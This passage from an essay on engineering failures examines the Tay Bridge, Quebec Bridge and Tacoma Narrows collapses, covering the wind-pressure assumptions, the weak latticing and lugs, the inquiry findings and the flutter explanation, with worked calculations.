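| William Pole, engineer called by Bouch's side | 20 |
| Benjamin Baker, engineer called by Bouch's side | 28 |
| James Brunlees, engineer advising the railway | 30 |
| Henry Law, engineer to the inquiry | 50 |
| Highest gauge reading at Greenwich | 50 |
| Highest British pressure reported by W. J. M. Rankine | 55 |

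Most of the engineers would have added a margin of safety to these figures. Law, for example, wanted bridges to withstand four times his figure of 50 pounds. Baker doubted the high readings because, in fifteen years of looking, he had never seen wind overturn a structure that could withstand 20 pounds. This was also an empirical rule, and its reliability depended on which structures and storms he had seen.

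### The advice that Bouch received

In October 1869 Bouch wrote to Colonel William Yolland, an inspector at the Board of Trade, to ask whether he had to allow for wind on open lattice girders of wrought iron with spans of up to 200 feet. Bouch said that he thought not, and Yolland replied that the Board did not take wind into account for such spans. The letters, printed on the *Court of Inquiry Findings* page of Martin's website, did not mention piers, and the high girders later had spans longer than 200 feet.

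In 1873 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, advised on a suspension bridge that Bouch was planning across the Firth of Forth. Airy said that wind pressure might reach 40 pounds per square foot in places but that 10 pounds was a reasonable average over a span of 1,600 feet. Several eminent engineers, including William Barlow, endorsed this.

Bouch told the inquiry that he had discussed a figure of 20 pounds for the Tay, but that the Forth advice had led him to assume 10 and make no special allowance for wind. His assistant, Allan Stewart, said the design figure was 20, with the usual margin. The original calculations had not survived in a usable form, so nobody could use them to settle the matter. Airy testified that his advice had applied only to the Forth and that 40 pounds could act on an entire span of the Tay Bridge.

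### Would a pier overturn?

A rough calculation shows why 10 pounds per square foot seemed to require no special precautions. Imagine a rigid pier that the wind tips over its downwind edge. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The pier, one span of girders and the train together weigh 500 tons, a round figure based on Lewis and Reynolds's estimates.
- Each pound per square foot of wind pressure pushes on the girders and train with a force of 1.5 tons. Martin and MacLeod (2004), in *The Tay Rail Bridge disaster revisited*, give a load of 41 tons at 28 pounds, which is close to this.
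- That force acts 95 feet above the feet of the columns.
- The outer columns stand 22 feet apart, so the weight acts 11 feet from the downwind edge.
- The wind is steady, it does not push on the pier itself, and the bolts at the base do not help.

The weight resists overturning with a turning effect of 500 × 11, or 5,500 foot-tons.

| Wind pressure (lb/sq ft) | Wind force (tons) | Turning effect of wind (foot-tons) | Factor of safety |
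|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 1,425 | 3.9 |
| 30 | 45 | 4,275 | 1.3 |

The pier's weight alone provides almost the customary factor of safety of 4 at Bouch's figure. The pier barely stands at 30 pounds and tips over at about 39, although the inquiry's experts calculated that it would tip over at about 35.

The diagonal ties in a real pier can break long before the pier tips over, because the wind pushes the top of the pier sideways and stretches them. The Open University's *5.12 Pole and Stewart report* works out from the two engineers' calculations that a wind of 30 pounds would put a force of about 22.5 tons on a tie. Five ties from the bridge broke in tests at an average load of 22.2 tons.

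### The Court of Inquiry

The Board of Trade appointed a court of three: Henry Rothery, a lawyer and the Commissioner of Wrecks, and his assessors, the engineers Yolland and Barlow. Both engineers had given or endorsed some of the advice on wind that Bouch cited in his defence. Robert Shiels argues in *A conflict of interest at the Tay Bridge disaster inquiry* (2024) that Yolland's presence was a procedural error.

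The three men agreed on most of the facts. According to the Open University's *5.13 Conclusion of the BoT enquiry*, they found no movement in the foundations and no fault in the proportions of the girders. The columns could carry the weight of the bridge and its trains, but the cross-bracing and its fastenings were too weak to resist the wind. They also criticised the workmanship, the supervision of the foundry and the railway's failure to enforce the speed limit.

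There was strong evidence of poor workmanship. Foundry workers had filled holes in the castings with "Beaumont egg", a paste of beeswax, rosin, iron filings and lampblack that looked like metal when they rubbed it with a stone. Some column walls were half an inch out of true. Henry Noble, the bricklayer Bouch employed to inspect the finished bridge, heard ties rattling in October 1878. He packed at least a hundred loose joints with pieces of iron without telling Bouch.

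The lugs were the weakest part. They held 22.2 tons in the tests, while the ties should have held 32.5 tons. The lugs' bolt holes had a taper left over from casting, which the makers should have drilled out. Each bolt therefore pressed on one edge of its hole and bent the lug as well as pulling it. If the pull acts a distance *e* from the middle of a section of depth *c*, the greatest stress is 1 + 6*e*/*c* times the stress from a central pull. Martin and MacLeod calculate that sound lugs would have held 59 tons. An *e* of just over a quarter of *c* is enough to reduce this to 22.2 tons.

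Yolland and Barlow signed a short report that attributed the collapse to weak bracing in a gale and blamed nobody. In a longer report, Rothery called the bridge "badly designed, badly constructed, and badly maintained" and held Bouch mainly responsible. He believed that his colleagues on the court agreed about Bouch but thought it was not their job to say so. When Bouch's solicitor asked them, they denied agreeing. Yolland and Barlow also wanted the Board of Trade to set a rule for wind pressure, whereas Rothery thought engineers should settle it among themselves.

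Bouch argued that the wind had blown carriages off the rails and into the girders. Most expert witnesses rejected this explanation, as did Rothery. Bouch died in October 1880, four months after the reports.

### Wind or fatigue

Martin and his colleague Iain MacLeod reconstructed the collapse with a computer model of one pier. The bolts at the base held the columns only to the top two courses of stone. In the model, a wind of about 53 miles per hour begins to lift the windward column and the stones attached to it, which puts more load on the ties. The weakest ties fail at 66 miles per hour and average ones at 68. Photographs of the ruined piers show the lifted stonework. The second tier of bracing carries the greatest load in the model, which fits the survival of the lowest tier on some fallen piers.

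Lewis and Reynolds think the bridge was already breaking up before the storm. They enlarged the inquiry's photographs and found lines on a broken lug that resemble the marks of fatigue, in which a crack grows in stages. Other lugs had broken on one side only. Painters who worked on the bridge in the summer of 1879 felt it sway enough to spill water from their pails when trains crossed in calm weather. Lewis and Reynolds suggest that a slight kink in the track started this swaying, which loosened the joints and cracked the lugs. On their account, a local train broke many more lugs earlier on the evening of the collapse, and the heavier express then brought the bridge down.

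Much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of the wind's strength. Lewis and Reynolds accept Baker's estimate that the pressure did not exceed 15 pounds per square foot, which he based on the lack of damage to nearby buildings. Scaling down Pole and Stewart's calculation in proportion gives a load of only about 11 tons on a tie in such a wind. That is half a tie's average strength, so some earlier damage would be needed to explain the collapse. Martin and MacLeod put the pressure between about 28 and 36 pounds, enough to break undamaged ties.

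The weather records support the higher figure. An observer three miles from the bridge recorded the wind twice a day. He recorded the top of the scale only once in the bridge's lifetime, less than two hours after the collapse. The captain of a ship moored nearby estimated the storm at force 10 or 11. The court had rejected Baker's argument because the buildings he examined were more sheltered than the high girders.

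Martin and MacLeod's case against fatigue is weaker. They estimated that trains had shaken the piers about 74,000 times, whereas a modern cast iron can survive about a million cycles at nearly half its breaking stress. They also calculated that gusts had used up only 7 per cent of the lugs' fatigue life. On a later page, *Fatigue Theory*, Martin raised the number of cycles to 370,000 and the damage from gusts to 16 per cent, or 62 per cent if Victorian iron resisted fatigue less well. Even these figures assume a lug strength of 40 tons, well above the 22.2 tons he and MacLeod had used before.

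Fatigue could have weakened some of the lugs, although wind overload alone is enough to explain the collapse. Testing directly for fatigue is difficult because many of the inquiry's cast-iron exhibits were lost in the London Blitz of 1940.

### Extrapolation, neglect or bad workmanship

Bouch applied the advice on wind beyond the range it was given for. Yolland's answer covered girders of up to 200 feet, but Bouch relied on it for longer spans and for the piers beneath them. Airy's average of 10 pounds per square foot was for a span more than six times as long as the high girders. Because gusts are local, the average pressure can be much higher over a short span than over a long one, so the figure was less safe for the Tay. Unlike the ancient catapult builders, Airy and Yolland had stated the range of their rules.

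The bridge's own record was also a poor guide to how it would fare in stronger winds. During its nineteen months of passenger service, the highest wind in the twice-daily readings before the disaster was a strong gale, with a mean speed of up to about 50 miles per hour. Wind force increases with the square of the speed, so a violent storm of 68 miles per hour exerts nearly twice as much force. Bouch's Redheugh Bridge in Newcastle stood for 25 years, but the engineer who condemned it in 1896 said that a pressure of only 19 pounds per square foot would have blown it over.

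Bouch could have found better figures for wind pressure. Martin's *Wind Theory* notes that French and American engineers were allowing 40 to 50 pounds per square foot, and that Bouch himself had used 30 in an earlier design for the Forth. His main error is therefore better described as neglecting a known load than as extrapolation alone.

Bad workmanship made the collapse more likely that night. Extending Martin and MacLeod's figures suggests that ties with the full strength of 32.5 tons would have held until the wind reached almost 80 miles per hour, which might have been just enough for the bridge to survive. Law and another engineer, John Cochrane, told the court that a properly made bridge would not have failed as this one did. It would still have had little margin against later storms. Instruments at the present Tay Bridge recorded a gust of 105 miles per hour in a January 2002 storm.

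### The new rule and the Forth Bridge

After the inquiry, the Board of Trade asked Barlow, Yolland and three others, including the physicist George Stokes, to recommend a wind pressure for railway bridges. They compared wind speeds and pressures at Bidston Observatory, near Liverpool, and found that the highest pressure in a gale was roughly *V*²/100, where *V* is now the average speed over an hour. An hourly average of 70 miles per hour therefore implied gust pressures of about 49 pounds per square foot, twice what Smeaton's table would give for a steady wind of that speed.

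They recommended that engineers design for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot with a factor of safety of 4, or 2 where only a structure's weight kept it from overturning. Under this rule, the pier in the earlier calculation would have to withstand 112 pounds per square foot without overturning. At the same weight, its outer columns would need to stand about 64 feet apart instead of 22. Barlow designed the replacement Tay Bridge, which opened in 1887 and has much wider piers.

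The railway companies also abandoned Bouch's Forth design, a suspension bridge with towers 600 feet high. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker replaced it with a massive steel cantilever bridge, designed under the new 56-pound rule and completed in 1890. Parliament required the Board of Trade to inspect the work at every stage, as the Open University notes. Baker measured wind pressures at the site and found that meteorologists had been overestimating them.

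## The Quebec Bridge collapse of 1907

Like the Forth Bridge, the Quebec Bridge was a steel cantilever, a structure whose arms project over the water from supports on each side. The construction magazine ENR records that it was to carry two railway tracks, two tram tracks, two roadways and two footpaths across the St Lawrence River. On each side of the river, a steel framework rested on a stone pier. One arm of each framework reached 500 feet back to an anchorage on the shore, and the other reached 562½ feet out over the water. A 675-foot span was to hang between the two outer arms. In this kind of framework, the bridge's weight stretches the upper members and compresses the lower ones, called the lower chords.

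The southern half of the bridge fell on 29 August 1907, during construction. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) traced the collapse to the lower chords of the shore arm, close to the pier. The weather was normal and the steel was good. Of the 86 men at work, 11 survived, which puts the death toll at 75, although Invention & Technology's *How Engineers Lose Touch* gives 74.

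### Theodore Cooper and the longer span

The Quebec Bridge Company had very little money. In 1899 it asked Theodore Cooper, an eminent New York bridge engineer, to judge the competing designs, and he chose a cantilever by the Phoenix Bridge Company of Pennsylvania, which had also submitted the lowest price. In May 1900 Cooper recommended lengthening the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, because the piers could then stand nearer the shore, where builders would finish them at least a year sooner and ice floes would threaten them less. *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907* (Pearson and Delatte, 2006) describes the 1,800-foot span as the longest cantilever anyone had attempted.

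Cooper also allowed higher stresses in the steel than the original specification did. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge Collapse* calculates that his limits were up to 9 per cent above modern American ones. The Royal Commission described his limits in its main findings as higher than any established by past practice, but noted in an appendix that New York's bridge department had already adopted limits as high for its great bridges.

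R. C. Douglas, the Canadian government's bridge engineer, objected to the high stresses in 1903. His chief then proposed to hire an independent engineer to check the plans. Cooper protested that this would make him a subordinate, went to Ottawa to argue his case, and won. From then on, everyone treated Cooper's approval as final. He was approaching seventy, in poor health and badly paid, and he had too few assistants. He never visited the bridge while the steelwork was going up.

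### How engineers designed steel columns

In engineering, any long part under compression is a column, even if it lies almost flat, as a lower chord does. A very short column fails when the steel itself gives way, and a very slender one buckles. Most bridge columns fall between these extremes, where theory was least reliable, so engineers loaded sample columns until they failed and fitted a formula to the results. They then set an allowable stress well below the stress at failure. A common American formula of the period was

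allowable stress = 16,000 − 70*L*/*r*,

in pounds per square inch. Here *L* is the column's length and *r*, the radius of gyration, measures how far the steel lies from the middle of the cross-section. A column 10 feet long with an *r* of 2.4 inches has an *L*/*r* of 50, so the formula allows 12,500 pounds per square inch. A column four times as large in every direction also has an *L*/*r* of 50, and the formula allows it the same stress.

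Under the formula, size therefore makes no difference if *L*/*r* stays the same. This is reasonable for a solid, straight bar of uniform steel, but the large columns in bridges were built up from many plates, and *L*/*r* does not measure how firmly the plates are joined. A week after the collapse, the trade journal *Engineering News* pointed out that designers had applied the rules for ordinary columns to enormous ones. "Have we the confirmation of experiment as a warranty?" its reporter asked, in a passage reprinted in *Invention & Technology*.

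### How a latticed column fails

Each lower chord at Quebec consisted of four deep, narrow steel ribs, set side by side and joined by light diagonal bars called latticing. The latticing carries almost none of the compression directly, but it makes the ribs bend as one wide column instead of four thin ones. In the simpler case of two plates of thickness *t* with their centres a distance *h* apart, perfectly rigid latticing makes them 1 + 3(*h*/*t*)² times as stiff against sideways bending. For one-inch plates with centres ten inches apart, the factor is 301.

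In a perfectly straight column, the latticing has nothing to resist. Once the column bows, part of the compression acts sideways and pulls on the latticing. P. L. Szlapka, the Phoenix company's designing engineer, later gave the Royal Commission a calculation for chord A9L, one of the pair that failed first. It comes to the following:

- The chord had 780 square inches of steel at a stress of 18,000 pounds per square inch, so it carried about 14 million pounds.
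- It was 57 feet long and bowed by 1½ inches. If the two halves were straight and met at the middle, each would lean by 1½ inches in 28½ feet, or 1 in 228.
- The sideways force was therefore 14 million pounds divided by 228, or about 61,600 pounds.
- Four lattice bars shared this force. Because they sloped at about 45 degrees, each carried 1.4 times its quarter share, or about 21,600 pounds.

A bow of 2¼ inches would raise the force in each bar to about 32,000 pounds. As the bars stretch and their rivets give, the column bows further, which increases the force again. If the latticing breaks, the ribs can buckle separately. A formula based on *L*/*r* cannot predict this, because it gives the same allowable stress whether the latticing is strong or weak.

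In designing the bridge, Szlapka used a theory for sizing latticing that the Royal Commission called "very questionable". Engineers also often used lattice bars of the same size for all the members doing similar work in a bridge, even when the loads differed greatly. At Quebec, the lower chord at the shore end of the arm had a steel cross-section of 301 square inches, and A9L had more than two and a half times as much.

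### The error in the bridge's weight

Designers need to know a bridge's weight to choose the size of its parts, but the weight depends on those sizes. They therefore assume a weight, design the parts, add up the parts' weights and repeat until the assumed and calculated totals agree. For ordinary bridges, experience made the first estimate so accurate that designers did not always need to repeat the calculation. The Phoenix engineers did not repeat it for the Quebec Bridge, although nobody had experience with a bridge like it. The Royal Commission gives these weights of steel for the whole bridge.

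| Source of figure | Weight (million lb) |
|---|---|
| Phoenix tender for the 1,600-foot span, 1899 | 51.4 |
| Szlapka's estimate for the 1,800-foot span, April 1904 | 62.7 |
| Calculation from the finished drawings | 73.3 |
| Weighed steel for the southern half, doubled | 74.1 |

The bridge was thus 18 per cent heavier than Szlapka had assumed. A large increase over the weight estimated in the tender should have been expected, since the square-cube law implies that a bridge enlarged by one-eighth in every direction weighs 42 per cent more. The Royal Commission also concluded that the tender estimate had been too low even for the shorter span.

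By early 1905 the drawings for the shore arm were almost complete, and the engineers could have calculated its weight to within 2 per cent. Cooper learned of the error only from an inspector's report of 1 February 1906, when six of the arm's ten sections were already standing. He estimated that the extra weight would raise stresses by 7 to 10 per cent, for example from 20,000 pounds per square inch to between 21,400 and 22,000. The percentage increase in stress was smaller than that in weight partly because some of the stress came from train and wind loads, which had not changed. Cooper judged that the bridge was still safe and let the work continue.

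The Royal Commission thought the error in the assumed weight serious enough to condemn the finished bridge even if the chords had been well designed. However, the bridge fell during construction, before the lower chords had reached their full load. The extra weight brought the collapse forward, but the weak latticing was the main cause.

### Warnings from the site

In 1905, inspectors had noticed that ribs in some chords were slightly wavy before the chords carried any load, and had decided that the waviness did not matter. On 6 August 1907 Norman McLure, the inspector who reported to Cooper, wrote that ribs were out of line at a joint in the river arm. Cooper asked how this had happened. John Deans, the Phoenix company's chief engineer, thought that the ribs had left the workshop bent. Cooper suspected that a beam had struck them during construction. McLure was "reasonably sure" that they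 had bent under load. The three men exchanged letters for almost three weeks without settling the question, while construction added weight to the bridge.

On the morning of 27 August, another inspector, Kinloch, found one of the ribs of A9L bent 2¼ inches out of line. McLure had measured the same rib at ¾ inch little more than a week earlier. The inspectors posted their measurements to Cooper and to the Phoenix office instead of telegraphing, partly because the workmen were already uneasy. McLure also set off for New York to see Cooper.

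The foreman announced that he would stop work, but changed his mind overnight and moved the crane forward. Edward Hoare, the bridge company's chief engineer, accepted this because he feared that a stoppage would alarm the men and drive them to other jobs for the rest of the season. The engineers on site estimated that moving the crane would add only 50 pounds per square inch to the stress in the chord, less than 0.3 per cent of the stress it already carried. This estimate did not measure how close the latticing was to breaking.

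Arthur Birks, the Phoenix company's resident engineer, argued that the bends in the chords were old. He knew how carefully his colleagues had made their calculations, which put the chords far below their maximum load. He understood that if he was wrong, the bridge was doomed. Birks died in the collapse. The Royal Commission did not think his trust in his superiors unusual, but that trust led him to doubt the inspectors' observations instead of the theory.

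Cooper met McLure late on the morning of 29 August. At 12.16 he telegraphed the Phoenix office in Pennsylvania: "Add no more load to bridge till after due consideration of facts." He believed work had already stopped and thought a message to Phoenix would get a quicker result than one to Quebec. McLure had promised to telegraph Kinloch but did not. Deans read Cooper's message at about three o'clock and did not pass it on.

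Szlapka had meanwhile calculated that the lattice rivets in A9L were already at their maximum permitted stress, and the commissioners could not understand why he and his colleagues ignored this. That morning, Deans had assured Hoare that the chords were in the same condition as when they left the workshop. When McLure reached the Phoenix office late that afternoon, the engineers decided to wait until the next day. The bridge fell at almost the same time. STRUCTURE magazine's *Quebec Bridge, The First Failure, 1907* gives the time as about 5.30, and the Royal Commission estimated that the fall took no more than 15 seconds.

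The commissioners believed that nobody could have saved the bridge after 27 August, but that better judgement might have prevented the workers' deaths. They thought the bridge might have stood for several more days without more load.

### Missing knowledge and poor organisation

The Royal Commission concluded that engineers did not know enough about steel columns to design a bridge of this size economically. They could build a safe one, but only by using considerably more metal than might prove necessary with better knowledge. Engineers Ireland notes that textbooks and journals offered little help to anyone designing a large latticed column. The commissioners blamed errors of judgement by Szlapka and Cooper, but did not attribute those errors to neglect, a desire to save money or ignorance of what other engineers commonly knew.

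Extrapolation therefore explains this collapse better than it explains the Tay Bridge disaster, where Bouch could have found safer wind figures. Other explanations for the weak chords are less convincing. Workmen dropped A9L in the storage yard in 1905, and the commissioners could not rule out that this made it easier to bend. But they recorded no such accident for its partner, A9R, which failed almost immediately after A9L, and several other chords were also bending.

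The joints probably contributed to the collapse. During construction, neighbouring chords at first touched along only one edge, so the load entered them unevenly, and the bolted plates holding them together were too loose. Engineers at the company that built the replacement bridge thought the failure had begun at these joints. The commissioners agreed that poor joints had increased the force on the latticing. Builders had used the same method of assembly successfully on smaller bridges.

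However, engineers could have learned much more about these columns before building the bridge. The Phoenix company tested about seventy full-sized eyebars, the long steel bars that carried tension. Some were slightly weak, so Cooper ordered stronger steel for the rest. Nobody made the special tests needed to check the compression chords. After the collapse, the Phoenix company and the Royal Commission both tested columns, and the commissioners re-examined earlier American tests on full-sized ones. Within six months they were satisfied that the latticing was much too weak. The designers had far more time than that, because almost all work on the main design stopped between 1900 and 1903 for lack of money.

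An independent engineer would probably have questioned the high stresses, as Douglas had, and might have discovered the error in the weight. It is less certain that he would have noticed the weak latticing, since he would have had the same textbooks. The organisational failures are clearest in the last three days. The bridge company had appointed Hoare as chief engineer although its directors doubted that he could control the work, and the only man whose judgement everyone trusted was in New York.

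STRUCTURE magazine's *Quebec Bridge Part 2* records that Cooper told the Royal Commission he would take no part in correcting the design and that "younger and abler men" should do it. In 1916, the central span of the replacement bridge fell as crews were lifting it into place, killing 13 men. Builders completed the bridge in 1917.

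## The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse of 1940

The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which crossed an arm of Puget Sound in Washington State, departed from precedent by making it extremely narrow, shallow and light. Two American bridges already had main spans longer than its 2,800 feet, which counts against the common account that the collapse came from scaling up smaller suspension bridges. Most of the figures below come from WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, a website of the state's transport department.

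| Bridge | Main span (ft) | Width (ft) | Depth of stiffening (ft) | Depth to span | Width to span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington, 1931 | 3,500 | 106 | None at first | – | 1:33 |
| Golden Gate, 1937 | 4,200 | 90 | 25 | 1:168 | 1:47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone, 1939 | 2,300 | 74 | 11 | 1:209 | 1:31 |
| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | 2,800 | 39 | 8 | 1:350 | 1:72 |

### Deflection theory

In a suspension bridge, the deck hangs from cables strung between towers. A heavy load pulls the cables down where it stands and lets them rise elsewhere, so the deck changes shape as traffic moves. Engineers used to limit this movement with deep trusses along the sides of the deck. They sized the trusses using elastic theory, which assumes that the cables keep their original shape under load. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1*, the last major bridge designed this way was the Williamsburg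 Bridge of 1903 in New York, with trusses 40 feet deep.

The Austrian engineer Josef Melan developed a more accurate method, deflection theory, which allows for the movement of the cables. A bridge's own weight keeps its cables tight, and tight cables are harder to push out of shape, so a heavy bridge resists distortion even without trusses. Leon Moisseiff, an engineer in New York's bridge department, applied the theory to the Manhattan Bridge of 1909 and became its leading American advocate.

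A simple case that ignores any trusses shows how much the weight helps. Let *w* be the bridge's weight per foot, *L* its span and *f* the sag of its cables at midspan.

- The horizontal pull in the cables is *H* = *wL*²/(8*f*).
- Traffic weighing *p* per foot covers only the left half of the span. This has the same effect as a load of *p*/2 along the whole span, together with an extra *p*/2 pressing down on the left half and an equal force lifting the right half.
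- The even load tightens the cables but barely changes their shape. The uneven load makes the left half sink and the right half rise.
- Each half moves like a cable of length *L*/2 with an extra load of *p*/2, so its greatest movement is (*p*/2)(*L*/2)²/(8*H*). Substituting for *H* turns this into (*f*/8) × (*p*/*w*).

The movement thus depends on the ratio of the traffic's weight to the bridge's. The George Washington Bridge weighed about 31,000 pounds per foot of deck, and the main span at Tacoma weighed 5,700. If both had Tacoma's sag of 232 feet, traffic of 500 pounds per foot on half the span would move the heavier bridge by less than 6 inches and the lighter one by about 2½ feet. Othmar Ammann could therefore leave the stiffening trusses out of the George Washington Bridge, but Tacoma's weight gave it less than a fifth as much protection against an equal load.

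Deflection theory was nevertheless a good guide to how the Tacoma bridge would behave under traffic. *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the stiffness of the deck and the tension in the cables. On these figures, when one half of the span sank and the other rose, the cables supplied almost 99 per cent of the resistance and the girders little more than 1 per cent. Trusses 25 feet deep, with as much steel along the top and bottom as the girders had, would have been about ten times as stiff as the girders but would still have supplied only an eighth of the resistance.

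This reasoning fails when the deck bends into many short waves. Halving the length of the waves quadruples the cables' resistance and multiplies the girders' by sixteen. If the span had ten alternating humps and hollows, close to what the wind later produced, the girders would have supplied about a quarter of the total resistance. The deeper trusses, in their place, would have supplied more than three-quarters.

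Designers used deflection theory to calculate the effects of static loads, including wind, which they treated as a steady sideways push. The theory left out any up-and-down or twisting motion the wind might cause.

### The choice of a slender design

State engineer Clark Eldridge had first designed a bridge with a 2,600-foot span and 25-foot trusses, at an estimated cost of $11 million. It was already only 39 feet wide, because the forecast traffic justified only two lanes. The federal Public Works Administration, which was to pay much of the cost, thought the price too high. Moisseiff offered a design for $7 million. WSDOT reports that the agency made the state hire a more prominent consultant, though the agency's head later denied pressing for anyone in particular.

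Moisseiff lengthened the main span by 200 feet, the same increase that Cooper had made at Quebec. He also replaced the trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep. He had consulted on several of the country's largest suspension bridges but had never been the principal designer of one.

Three engineers reviewed the plans in August 1938. They had no time to check the stresses and relied on Moisseiff's reputation. They admitted that the narrowness was "without precedent" but argued that it "should give no concern". They thought the only limit on narrowness was how far the deck could lean sideways in the wind without frightening drivers. They cited the George Washington Bridge as proof that a bridge could do without stiffening trusses, and thought the Tacoma span could safely be even longer.

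Their comparison was reasonable for traffic, because a two-lane bridge carries less of it and needs less weight to resist it. But the wind is just as strong on a bridge with fewer lanes. Another reviewer recommended a wider bridge if the extra cost was reasonable, although he said he was not qualified to check the design of a long suspension bridge. The state kept Moisseiff's proportions.

### Earlier warnings

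Between 1818 and 1889, windstorms destroyed or seriously damaged ten suspension bridges, seven in Europe and three in the United States. One was the Wheeling Suspension Bridge in West Virginia, which fell in 1854. *Structural instability of nonlinear plates modelling suspension bridges* (2015) quotes a description of how it "twisted and writhed, and was dashed almost bottom upward". The Brighton Chain Pier in England also twisted before it collapsed in 1836.

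John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, concluded from such failures that a suspension bridge needed protection against motion as well as strength. He gave his bridges heavy decks, stiffening trusses and inclined stays running from the towers to the deck. His precautions worked, and the Brooklyn Bridge, which opened in 1883, did much to overcome public distrust of suspension bridges. Later designers gradually removed the trusses and stays. Their largest bridges were so heavy that wind hardly moved them, so the earlier collapses seemed to be a problem only for small, light bridges.

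Aircraft engineers knew more about these motions. Scanlan's *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (2002) recounts that the wings, tails and wires of First World War aircraft sometimes shook violently in flight. By the late 1930s, aircraft engineers had a sound theory of how thin wings begin to flutter. Flutter is a vibration that grows because its own motion draws energy from a steady wind. The theory did not apply directly to a bridge deck, which is much blunter, but it showed that a steady wind could cause a growing vibration.

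The most recent warnings came from Moisseiff's own work. When the Tacoma bridge began to move, he told the state that he had seen similar but smaller movements at the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge and at Deer Isle in Maine. Engineers were reassured because neither bridge had failed, although both were less slender than the Tacoma bridge.

### Four months of bouncing

The builders noticed the span moving in the wind while they were laying the deck. Moisseiff assured them this was not a problem. David Glenn, the Public Works Administration's engineer on site, refused to recommend accepting the bridge because he considered the design faulty, but his superiors overruled him. The bridge opened on 1 July 1940. On windy days, drivers saw the cars ahead disappear behind waves in the road, and people nicknamed the bridge "Galloping Gertie".

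Engineers tried several remedies:

- They installed hydraulic buffers between the deck and the towers in May, before the bridge opened.
- They ran diagonal ties from the cables to the girders in the main span.
- They tied the side spans to concrete blocks with cables, which snapped in the first windstorm.

None of this stopped the bouncing. Meanwhile, Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, was testing a 54-foot model of the bridge. He suspected that the girders' flat sides were part of the cause, and suggested either drilling holes in them or covering them with rounded fairings to deflect the wind. The state chose the fairings and ordered steel for them in early November.

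Eldridge told a newspaper that the motion was harmless. He said the designers had allowed for the main span to rise and fall by 10 feet or more as the temperature changed, so a 4-foot bounce could not strain it. This was a sound argument about how far the bridge could bend, but it assumed that the motion would keep the same size and form. Four months of harmless bouncing seemed to support that assumption.

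### The collapse on 7 November

Early on 7 November the wind blew steadily at 38 miles per hour, and by ten o'clock it had reached 42. Smeaton's table gives the pressure of a 42-mile-per-hour wind as less than 9 pounds per square foot, below even the 10 pounds that Bouch had assumed for the Tay Bridge.

The deck was moving up and down 38 times a minute, by about 3 feet from top to bottom. A few minutes after ten, the motion suddenly changed, and the two halves of the main span began to twist in opposite directions about 12 times a minute while the middle of the span stayed almost level. At worst, the deck tilted 45 degrees one way and then 45 degrees the other.

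Three people who had been on the bridge in their cars crawled to safety, according to STRUCTURE magazine (2022). Olson, Wolf and Hook add in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (2015) that Farquharson walked out to rescue a dog from one of the cars, but it bit him and would not leave. The dog was the only casualty. A 600-foot length of road fell at 11.02, and most of the rest of the main span followed about six minutes later.

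Olson and his co-authors also found that a mistake in converting the film made the twisting look 50 per cent too fast in the videos that many physics students have watched.

### Flutter and resonance

Two days after the collapse, the *New York Times* attributed it to resonance, and physics textbooks later repeated the explanation. Resonance occurs when an outside force repeats at an object's natural frequency, the rate at which the object vibrates on its own once disturbed. A child's swing goes higher if someone pushes it each time it comes back, but not if the pushes come at random.

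A steady wind can push on a blunt object at regular intervals, because it sheds whirlpools of air, or vortices, alternately from the object's top and bottom. At that day's wind speed, vortices would have left the deck about once a second, while the deck twisted once every five seconds, so the pushes were out of time with the twisting. The engineers Billah and Scanlan used this mismatch to reject the resonance explanation in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks* (1991). They also pointed out that resonance is strongest at one wind speed, while the force that drove the twisting kept increasing as the wind rose.

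Their alternative was flutter. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* describes it with a short equation. If *θ* is the angle of the deck, *θ*′ its speed of twisting and *θ*″ the rate at which that speed changes, then

*θ*″ + (*b* − *a*)*θ*′ + *ω*²*θ* = 0.

The term *ω*²*θ* represents the bridge's stiffness, which pulls the deck back towards level. The term *bθ*′ represents damping, the loss of energy through friction in the structure, which makes any vibration die away. The term *aθ*′ represents the effect of the wind, and *a* depends on the wind's speed. In a light wind *a* is negative, so the air adds to the damping. In a stronger wind *a* is positive, and the air pushes the deck in the direction in which it is already moving. Once *a* exceeds *b*, the total damping is negative. The solution is approximately

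*θ* = *A* e^((*a* − *b*)*t*/2) cos(*ωt*),

where *A* is the initial size of the twist and *t* is time.

If *a* exceeds *b* by 0.01 per second, the twist doubles about every 140 seconds and grows from 1 degree to 45 degrees in less than 13 minutes. If *b* exceeds *a* by the same amount, the twist halves about every 140 seconds. A slightly stronger wind can therefore turn a vibration that dies away into one that destroys the bridge. A static load test would not reveal the danger, because it measures stiffness, not *a* or *b*.

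The deck's motion helps create the force that drives it. As the deck tilts, a large vortex forms behind the windward girder, above or below the road, and drifts across the deck. The low pressure inside the vortex pulls on the deck. Above a certain wind speed, this pull acts mostly in the direction the deck is twisting and so adds energy to the motion.

Resonance does help explain the earlier bouncing. In a computer simulation by Song and colleagues, vortices came off a stationary deck at almost the natural frequency of an up-and-down motion with five full waves along the span, similar to the motion witnesses saw. Such bouncing normally stops growing at some point, and the bridge's behavior in the months before the collapse seemed to confirm this. Internet Scout notes that Billah and Scanlan were willing to call flutter a form of resonance if the definition included impulses that the bridge's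 own motion produces. The textbooks were wrong to attribute the twisting to a periodic force from outside the bridge.

### How the twisting began

Flutter explains why the twisting grew, but not why it began that morning after months in which the bridge had only bounced. At midspan, diagonal ties joined each girder to the cable above it through a metal band clamped around the cable. The band on the north side slipped, and the official investigators thought this probably started the twisting.

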